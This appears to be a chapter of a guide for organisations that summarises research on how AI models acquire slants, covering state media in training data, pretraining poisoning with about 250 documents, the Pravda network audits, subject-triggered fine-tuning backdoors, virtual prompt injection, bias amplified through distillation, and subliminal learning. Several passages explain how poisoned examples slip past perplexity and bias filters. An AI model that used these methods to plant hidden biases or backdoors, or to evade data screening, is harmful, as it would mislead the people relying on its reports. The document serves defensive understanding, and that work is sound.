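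An office can deal with bad retrieval in an afternoon by turning off web search or restricting it to trusted sources. Neither step changes what the model learned in training. To change that, the developer has to filter the data before training the next model, or someone has to retrain the current one. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the influence of particular training material without making the model worse.

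An open-weight model running on an office's own computers has no web search unless someone adds it. Without search, any slant it has towards a government comes from its training or its instructions. Adding search may make its answers more current, but it also exposes them to whatever people have published since the model was trained.

A tester can find out which route a false claim took by asking the same question with search on and off. If the claim disappears when search is off, it probably came from a retrieved page. If it persists, the model may have learned it in training or made it up. Dates also help, because a model can't have learned in training about events that happened after its developer collected the data.

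### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on training. They ran six studies of *state-coordinated media*, meaning news that a state has scripted or selected. Five of the studies are about China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

The first study searched for such text in CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl with duplicates already removed. It used 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. It compared these with the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX and counted a match when two documents shared many of the same five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from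 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, where people had copied or quoted the official wording. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would still have kept most of this text.

The researchers also found 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia's own site. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it counts copies of state text but not copies of Wikipedia. When they searched for both in the same way, they found 12 times as much state text as Wikipedia text.

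CulturaX shows what text was available to developers, but the companies behind commercial models don't disclose what they trained on, so the second study tested this indirectly. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave commercial models the first ten words, and checked whether the models supplied the rest almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. A model is unlikely to guess so many words by chance, so these models had probably been trained on the phrases.

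Only the third study tests directly whether state text causes a slant, because the researchers controlled the training data. They started with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made separate versions by continuing its pretraining on Chinese text that was either scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same English-language fine-tuning so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the model without the extra Chinese text.

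After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar events, so the model didn't become more favourable just by learning Chinese or seeing more news. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

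The effect may not be the same size in commercial models. The researchers added the state text at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be influenced most by what they train on last. Llama 2's training data also included little other Chinese text to dilute the state text. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. They repeated it on the newer Llama 3.1, but nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can repeat it on those models' full training data.

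If state text influences commercial models, the models should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, because a model's answers draw most on text in the language of the question. The fourth study tested this by having nine research assistants compare pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

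Larger models from the same company showed a bigger difference. With another model as judge, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, so paying for a more capable model would not have avoided the problem.

In the fifth study, the researchers repeated the comparison with questions real people had asked and found the same pattern. They also found that half of Chinese-speaking users' requests to ChatGPT on political subjects were for text such as school essays or work documents, and another 18.4% were for help with proofreading, translation or summarising. Offices use models in similar ways, and much of the resulting text is presumably for other people to read.

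These two studies show that changing the language changes the answer. They can't show that state media are the reason, because Chinese text written without official involvement may also be more favourable to China than English text is. The sixth study tested for the same pattern in 37 countries, each with at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with the answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. But the trend was specific to questions about the country itself, and it persisted when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. These results make it harder to attribute the trend to a quirk of English or to some languages being more positive in general.

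AI companies have since retired most of the models in the published studies. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the more the models' answers in the local language favoured the government (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models also completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones had.

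He found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both Chinese and English. A tester who compared only this model's answers in the two languages might conclude that it was fairly consistent, and miss that both sets of answers were slanted. Official evaluations of Chinese models are relevant to this problem when an office chooses a supplier.

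Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence these models, but predicts that they will try. Even without a deliberate effort, an analyst who asks about Vietnamese politics in Vietnamese may get an account more favourable to the government than a colleague who asks in English. Neither will see the sources behind the answer, so they can't discount any that are biased.

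### How many planted documents it takes

Chinese state media have had decades and enormous budgets to fill the web, but an attacker with a narrower aim may need far less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mixed poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

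Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The largest dataset in the study had 260 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If each poisoned document had 2,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about two of every million tokens. One person could write that much, but crawlers would still have to collect it and the developer's filters would have to let it through.

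The main experiments planted a very simple behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. Gibberish would be a nuisance in an office, but staff would notice it. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model favour a supplier or cast doubt on a government.

Opinions would probably be harder to plant. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents. Millions of documents mention France or Toyota, and they disagree with one another, so 250 more would probably make little difference. Developers also fine-tune their models after pretraining, which might weaken a planted opinion. But if competing text protects well-known subjects, obscure ones are much less safe. If only a few dozen pages mention a small contractor, someone who publishes 250 more will have written most of what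 the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and it deserves an experiment.

Research on medical falsehoods is more relevant to the problem of slanted reports. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used public dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to assess medical models. A benchmark that samples a whole field can easily miss damage to a few subjects within it.

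The same weakness appeared when researchers altered a finished model directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, they inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. This attack requires access to the weights, so a web publisher couldn't carry it out, but someone modifying an open-weight model could. In both cases, a doctor who happened to ask about the affected subject could have caught the error.

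### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting text for AI models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unconnected with the newspaper Pravda. It launched in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes how it republishes material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year.

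Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, and called this *LLM (large language model) grooming*. That inference is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the lack of human readers, and someone might also run such a network because a sponsor pays by the article.

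NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put 32 times |
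| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, assuming the claim is true, or seeking misinformation | Yes or no, with an explanation and sources |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeat a claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that link to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to the network, but different rates of chatbots endorsing its claims. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (The app, which belongs to Donald Trump's media company, was never available in Ukraine.) Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it. A model that tends to agree with its user is more likely to fail the first question. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also written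 as if by a user trying to produce misinformation.

Different scoring rules explain some of the remaining difference. In the Harvard study, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support a false claim. About ten others presented the sites as one side of a set of conflicting reports. Under its rule about caveats, NewsGuard might well have counted some of those as failures. The stricter rule has some merit for an analyst, because calling an invented event "disputed" in a briefing already gives it more credibility than it deserves.

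Neither study is strong enough to settle the matter. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its coding scheme. Their own 416 answers came from 13 questions asked on a single day, so one unusual question could have shifted the result a lot. The lower figure is probably closer to what someone asking neutral questions would have seen. But people at work don't always ask neutral questions. An analyst whose manager wants to know why a supplier has been failing may well ask the model that question, which assumes that the supplier has been failing.

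Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause. All 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The researchers attribute the links to *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, and argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to broad questions too.

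This is persuasive evidence that the network had not changed the models' general picture of the war, but less persuasive evidence that planting doesn't matter, since a void contains no false claims until somebody publishes them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but note that the network translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not other media cover the subject. At 3.6 million articles a year, however, the network will fill many voids without targeting them.

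The dispute also blurs the difference between training and retrieval. NewsGuard says the network infiltrates "retrieved data", yet describes grooming as saturating training data. The chatbots in the Harvard study could search the web, and a link to a recent article is normally a sign that the chatbot found it by searching. Neither study shows that Pravda's articles changed any model's weights.

### Later audits

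In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots repeated the network's claims or failed to address them 24% of the time, down from about 52% on the same measure in March. The models may have improved, or the claims in the second test may have been easier to counter.

The largest audit by far is Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). They generated questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, which left less room to pick questions that suit a conclusion. Their *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions based on propaganda agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. No model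 was best on every measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

Models do much worse on subjects chosen to expose their weaknesses. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks online disinformation, commissioned a test using only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, though many of these answers included a warning or a rebuttal. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (roughly 34% of all its answers).

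These figures don't contradict those of Greene and Shapiro. One test estimates how often models repeat propaganda across a broad set of questions about Ukraine, and the other shows how badly they can do on questions chosen to be difficult. The first is somewhat reassuring for an office writing about a well-known subject, but the second is more relevant to one investigating a minor official or a village near the front line.

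One question in the GDI test was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media said in July 2026 that it had, but GDI says it had not. Mistral received the question eight times, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence. A reviewer who asked only once and was told there was no evidence would not have known that another user might be told yes.

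Another audit in 2026, by the British think tank Demos, concerned a different Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which was founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and is under EU sanctions. Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, and 52% refuted them. The remaining 31% used the foundation's narratives without mentioning where they came from, so readers could not take the source into account.

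The language of the question matters in retrieval as well as in training. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Four AI assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The figure for answers in Russian about the Swedish election was 20.9%.

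The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, although the assistants rarely identified them that way. The citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the main explanation. Their number didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute them to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, but a report that draws on one government's media may well reflect that government's choice of which facts to include.

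Blocking known propaganda sites from a model's search results may help less than expected. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34, though the sample is too small to draw a conclusion either way. Other sites may have carried the same claims. NewsGuard had made a similar point about the Pravda network, which keeps adding domains and whose material is also available from its original publishers.

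### When a model's output becomes a source

Text that a model writes can also end up on the web, where crawlers may collect it to train the next model. For example, a propagandist could use a model to write articles containing a false claim, other sites could copy them, and someone could cite a copy in an encyclopedia. A later model could then learn the claim from several sources that look independent. Researchers and companies have observed parts of this loop, but only separately.

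People use models to write propaganda. InternetUA reports that OpenAI blocked accounts that were linked to Rybar, a Russian network, and had used ChatGPT to produce material for influence campaigns. In August 2026, OpenAI disrupted another campaign that it believed to be Russian. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*, the campaign centred on the website of a supposed think tank. A hurried analyst would be more likely to rely on a think tank than on an anonymous social media account, and a search tool might be too.

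Propaganda also reaches places that lend it credibility. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports links to the network among Wikipedia's sources, in the notes that X users write to correct misleading posts, and in chatbots' answers. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so a claim that gets into one of its articles may reach models whose developers have blocked every Pravda site. The Chinese material in CulturaX shows that official wording can spread through unofficial sites and into a training set on a large scale, though that material was written mostly by people.

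It is plausible but unproven that a claim can pass from one model's output, through publication, into the weights of a later model. Nobody appears to have traced a particular claim along this whole path. Doing so would be difficult because developers rarely publish their training data, and a widespread claim could have entered it from many different pages.

Text written by one model can also reach another through search, without any training. Someone publishes an article that a model wrote, and another model's search tool finds it soon afterwards. Lawfare describes how AI systems collect and summarise narratives that have saturated fringe websites, which reinforces those narratives further.

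An organisation can also add to the problem by accident. Before someone noticed the invented references in Deloitte's report, other people could have cited them because they trusted the firm. Similarly, if office staff save AI-written summaries in an archive that the model searches, next year's report may cite this year's summary as a separate source. The two documents would then agree about a supplier because one was copied from the other. Staff can prevent this by marking AI-written documents and keeping them out of the search, provided they start before the archive fills up.

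## How a bias is trained in and passed on to later models

Fine-tuning a model gives someone more control over its biases than planting text on the web, because they choose every training example. Planted text may have no effect if crawlers don't copy it, developers' filters remove it or other pages contradict it. Once a model is biased, the bias can spread to models that other people make by starting from the same weights or by training on text that the biased model generated.

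### A subject as the trigger

A fine-tuning example usually consists of a request and the answer the trainer wants. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each fragment of that answer more probable.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on several thousand ordinary answers and a few hundred about one shipbuilder that dwell on its delays and say little about its successes. The training makes critical wording more probable whenever the text concerns that shipbuilder, even in answers to requests that weren't among the examples. The shipbuilder becomes a trigger for the bias, though nobody has written a rule that mentions it. The ordinary answers help keep the model's behaviour on other subjects unchanged.

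Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors triggered by the meaning of a request from older ones triggered by particular words. If the trigger is an odd word or phrase, the attacker has to get it into the victim's documents, where a careful reader may question it. If it is a subject, the attacker can wait for the victim to raise it. For example, an office that buys ships will eventually ask its model about shipbuilders in its own words, and neither a reader nor a scanner will find anything strange in the request.

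*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, shows how reliable such a trigger can be. A researcher at the company fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs to insert potentially malicious code whenever they worked on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models did so in 100% of their answers to such requests and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

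Using a subject as the trigger also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Hardly anyone will guess a secret password, but an office can list the subjects it works on and test the model on each. The office then has to recognise a slant in the answers, which is harder than recognising malicious code.

### Virtual prompt injection

The strongest method that Das and colleagues tested is *virtual prompt injection*, which other researchers had introduced. An attacker instructs a capable model to, for example, describe a certain politician negatively, and has it answer questions about that politician. The attacker then fine-tunes the victim's model on the questions and slanted answers, without the instruction. The victim's model learns to answer questions about the politician as though it had received the instruction. Inspecting the system prompt won't reveal this, because the bias is in the model's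 weights.

Earlier studies mostly assumed the attacker was an outsider who slipped a few bad examples into someone else's training data. Das and colleagues assume the attacker is the distributor, who fine-tunes an existing model and uploads it to a hub such as Hugging Face. A distributor can slant as many training examples as they like, because the people who download the model never see them.

The researchers tried to make Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, either more critical or more favourable on three subjects: abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. A second AI model rated how negative the answers were, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely).

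The original model averaged 0.13. The strongest version of virtual prompt injection raised this to 0.48 and another version to 0.37, while methods that relied on trigger words reached only 0.17 to 0.22. These figures are averages, not attack success rates, so 0.48 could mean that every answer was moderately critical or that harsh answers alternated with mild ones. An office would notice the second pattern more easily.

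Ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the change. The original model answered 46% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and so did the models altered by virtual prompt injection. Most of the other altered models were within five percentage points of that score. One training method caused the largest drops, in one case to 19%, which is worse than guessing. A buyer would reject that model for its low score without learning that it was biased.

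The strongest method, virtual prompt injection, worked at least as well when 5% of the examples were slanted as when all of them were, so it didn't need the distributor's freedom to slant everything. Plain fine-tuning on slanted answers that Llama-2 had written itself had no effect on average at 5%, and raised the score to about 0.42 at 100%. Das and colleagues suspect that virtual prompt injection did better because a more capable model, GPT-4, had written its examples. If they are right, well-written propaganda is more effective training material than clumsy propaganda, and an attacker can use a capable model to produce it instead of good writers.

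### Why criticism took hold and praise did not

Attempts to make the model more favourable barely worked. The lowest negativity score in any test was 0.10, down from the original 0.13, and some attempts made the answers more negative.

Das and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model was already positive about these subjects, so training had little room to make it more positive. The second is that the favourable training answers had higher *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, than the critical ones, so training had to change the model more to make it produce them. This difference appeared for all three subjects (for Joe Biden, 7.24 against 5.39).

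A third explanation is that the rating scale measures negativity, so a neutral answer and a very positive one can both score close to 0. A model could have become noticeably more enthusiastic about OpenAI without much change in its score. The result is therefore good evidence that criticism is easy to plant, but weaker evidence that praise is difficult to plant.

Other experiments suggest that a model can be trained to give praise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a summariser more positive about a chosen name, and Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to the Chinese government by training it on scripted news. An attacker who wants a supplier to win a contract could instead train the model to criticise the other bidders. This would work just as well, and Das and colleagues found it easier than training a model to give praise.

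The study shows that someone can tie a slant to a subject without visibly damaging the model, and that some methods do this better than others. But it used Llama-2-7B, a very weak model by the standards of 2026, so it doesn't show how strong the slant would be in a current model. Newer models might pick up a slant from fewer examples, or their more extensive training might make their views harder to shift. Das and colleagues expect a model's size and design to make little difference, but they tested only one other model, a larger version of Llama 2. They also relied on an AI judge without checking its ratings against people's.

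Small models still matter to offices because they are the ones that run on an office's own computers. Many of them were trained on the outputs of larger models, so their users also depend on what the larger models learned.

### From teacher to student

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with far less power than a distributor. The attacker contributes a few examples to a teacher model's fine-tuning data but has no other access and doesn't know which models the company will use. Companies often buy such examples from vendors, who may employ thousands of remote contractors with little supervision, so one dishonest contractor could be enough to carry out the attack.

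The teacher in the main experiment was a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, 25 of which (0.25%) they had poisoned. Each poisoned example summarised a product review and also advertised an invented company called Gibble. After this training, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its product review summaries.

Next, the teacher answered 5,000 requests, and the researchers trained a student with 2 billion weights on the answers. The student advertised Gibble in 76.9% of its summaries. When a customer complained that a thin glass had broken and cut their feet, the student summarised the complaint accurately, then suggested looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping".

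Neither model mentioned Gibble in any of the other tasks the researchers tried, even closely related ones like summarising film reviews. The poisoning also didn't noticeably affect their scores on questions from MMLU. A tester could have spent a week examining the student's summaries of films, articles and news and concluded that it was sound.

The 25 poisoned examples may have been enough partly because the teacher's ordinary examples apparently included no summaries of product reviews, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the poisoned ones. Chaudhari and colleagues also used a small dataset. Anthropic reports that in pretraining, the number of poisoned documents matters, not their share. If the same is true of fine-tuning, 25 examples might also be enough in a set of a million, but this experiment can't show that.

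The student's bias was stronger than the teacher's by 7.5 percentage points. That difference alone could be chance, because the results varied by more than that between runs. But the student was also more biased than its teacher when the researchers used other models and other planted behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Gibble in product summaries | Gemma, Gemma | 69.4% | 76.9% |
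| The same | Qwen, Qwen | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| The same | Qwen, Gemma | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| The same | Gemma, Qwen | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Adding a link to a fraudulent site | Gemma, Qwen | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Setting children's poems in the United States | Gemma, Qwen | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Recommending meat in summaries of recipe reviews | Gemma, Qwen | 46.8% | 72.4% |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Choosing a student from a different family therefore gave no protection.

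The last two behaviours are the most relevant to slanted reports because they involve a theme rather than a fixed name or link. Chaudhari and colleagues used them as harmless stand-ins for political narratives, which their organisations' rules prevented them from testing. A political slant would probably spread in a similar way, but a model may have stronger existing tendencies when it writes about politics than when it recommends side dishes.

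### Why the student can be worse than the teacher

In a second, *untargeted* version of the attack, the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks to make the bias as widespread as possible. They then tested the teacher and the student on 50 tasks that neither had been trained on in the experiment. The teacher advertised Gibble in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%, or 6.0 times as often. The largest increase was from 1.6% in a Qwen teacher to 46.8% in its Gemma student, a 29.2-fold rise.

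Chaudhari and colleagues measure this amplification more thoroughly than they explain it, but much of it probably comes from the share of training examples that contained an advertisement. Only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 examples did. The teacher then advertised Gibble in about 69% of its answers to the kinds of request used for distillation, so nearly 3,500 of the student's 5,000 examples contained an advertisement. The student therefore learned that answers normally include one, which would explain why it also advertised in new tasks.

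Testing the teacher is therefore not enough for a company that distils its own model. A tester who read 50 of the Qwen teacher's answers to unfamiliar tasks would have about a 45% chance of seeing no mention of Gibble (0.984⁵⁰). Ten of the student's answers would almost certainly reveal the problem. Amplification makes a bias more harmful but also easier to find, provided someone tests the model that people will actually use.

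The targeted version is harder to catch because the bias stays within one task in both models. An attacker who cared about only one kind of report would presumably choose it.

### Why data filters missed the examples

A developer who buys fine-tuning examples can screen them before training. Chaudhari and colleagues tried three kinds of filter on their poisoned examples, and all three failed.

The first filter checked for high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, on the theory that tampered text is often awkward. The poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean ones. A language model had written the poisoned answers, so they were fluent and predictable to another language model. A filter that removed the most improbable text would have removed clean examples first.

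The second was a set of three programs that detect bias in the form of insults, hateful language and contempt for social groups, none of which an advertisement contains. One program classed 61.4% of the clean answers as negative in tone but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones, so the poisoned answers looked more balanced.

The third was a general language model that rated each example for any kind of bias from 1 to 10. Its ratings of the poisoned examples were indistinguishable from those of clean ones. The researchers had prepared for this kind of check by having one model revise the poisoned answers until another rated them as nearly unbiased. The rater was a Qwen2 model with 32 billion weights, and a current model might do better. But detection would still be difficult because each example is unobjectionable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

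This suggests looking at the whole dataset instead of single examples. For instance, a developer could search for names that keep appearing in the answers but not in the requests. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this, and such a search would find the name Gibble more easily than a preference for meat.

They recommend writing rules for each task and having a model check every example against them. A rule that a summary of a product review must not suggest other products, for example, would have caught the advertisements. This kind of check would be less likely to catch a summary that leaves out the strongest criticism, unless the checking model also read the review and judged which points mattered. An office that downloads a finished model can't use any of these filters, because it doesn't have the training data.

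### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these filters depend on the bias being somewhere in the text. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data didn't mention the animal. They trained a student model on the numbers, and when asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

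The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting weights. Giving the teacher a preference slightly changes its weights, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. If a student that started from the same weights learns to reproduce those numbers, its weights tend to change in the same direction as the teacher's did, and it acquires some of the preference. A student that started from different weights can learn the same numbers through quite different changes.

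Later work has complicated the condition on ancestry. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. A student counted as affected if it favoured the chosen animal more than every student trained on an unbiased model's numbers did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students affected | Median rise in preference among them |
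|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A preference can pass between unrelated models through numbers, but usually only weakly. The models in this table have 160 million weights, and the strongest transfers between different models often followed training so long that it also damaged the student's command of language. The effect may disappear in larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two models with about 7 billion weights, OLMo and Qwen, and found none in either direction.

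Ancestry mattered much less when Tang and colleagues used a form of distillation that gives the student more information. A student is usually trained only on the teacher's words, but a developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and related models had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use such methods. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose can contain more hints that a filter doesn't recognise than numbers can.

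Most of this research concerns traits as simple as a liking for cats, which is harmless. The most troubling result so far is in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), where a teacher model passed on a backdoor to a student model. The researchers trained the teacher to answer in French when a request contained a woman's name, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student from the same base model on those numbers. The student saw no names or French in this training, yet it answered in French for 23.5% of requests with a woman's name, and for none with a man's name or no name. For women's names that were also absent from the teacher's training, the rate was 20.2%.

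Dubiński and colleagues chose this test partly because they worry about secret loyalties, which also appear only under certain conditions. They showed that a student can inherit both a behaviour and its trigger from data that contain neither. But they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, and the student was still much less consistent than the teacher. The amount of transfer also depended heavily on the set-up, and answering in French is a far simpler behaviour than subtly serving someone's interests.

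Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a finding that most of the effect comes from a few positions in the data, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or numbers. Excluding these positions from training mostly stops the transfer, but a developer would have to know which alternative teachers to compare. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed the effect without LoRA, so avoiding the shortcut probably wouldn't prevent it.

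*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models also become more likely to show traits similar to the teacher's, for example by naming a similar colour as their favourite. If this extends to more serious preferences, a tester who checks only for the teacher's known bias might miss a related one in the student.

For most offices, subliminal learning is a smaller worry than the ordinary transfer that Chaudhari and colleagues measured, which was much stronger and happened easily across model families. Subliminal learning matters most to a developer who uses one version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model. The developer can read every line of the data, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a trait. With a record of which model wrote the data, they would at least know which teacher to test.

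### What it costs

Katie Paxton-Fear ran the experiment that Priyadarshini reported, in which poisoning an open-weight model took about an hour and less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the security company Semgrep. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, she needed only ten malicious training examples. The backdoor she planted could let an attacker run commands on a victim's computer, so the experiment does not show how much it would cost to train a political or commercial bias into a model.

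AISLE's demonstration took similarly little computing power. Each of the five models needed one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, for between 14 minutes and a few hours.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for what it costs to train a model to slant its reports. The computing should cost about the same as for planting malicious code, because fine-tuning takes no more work for answers about suppliers than for answers about software. Checking the result would probably take longer, because the attacker has to read many reports to judge whether the slant is strong enough to influence a decision and faint enough to escape notice, whereas malicious code is either in the answer or not.

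Much of the recent research concerns code for this reason, and because the damage can be immediate. For example, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft published work on poisoned coding assistants in November 2026. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported the same day that Microsoft had also shown how small changes to a model's weights could create a backdoor. Microsoft had not seen anyone use that technique in a real attack.

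At these prices, training is the easy part of an attack. The attacker still has to persuade an organisation to use the model or a developer to build on it. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found suggests that attackers can do this largely through a familiar name and a high download count.

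## Choosing a model: its maker, its history and its files

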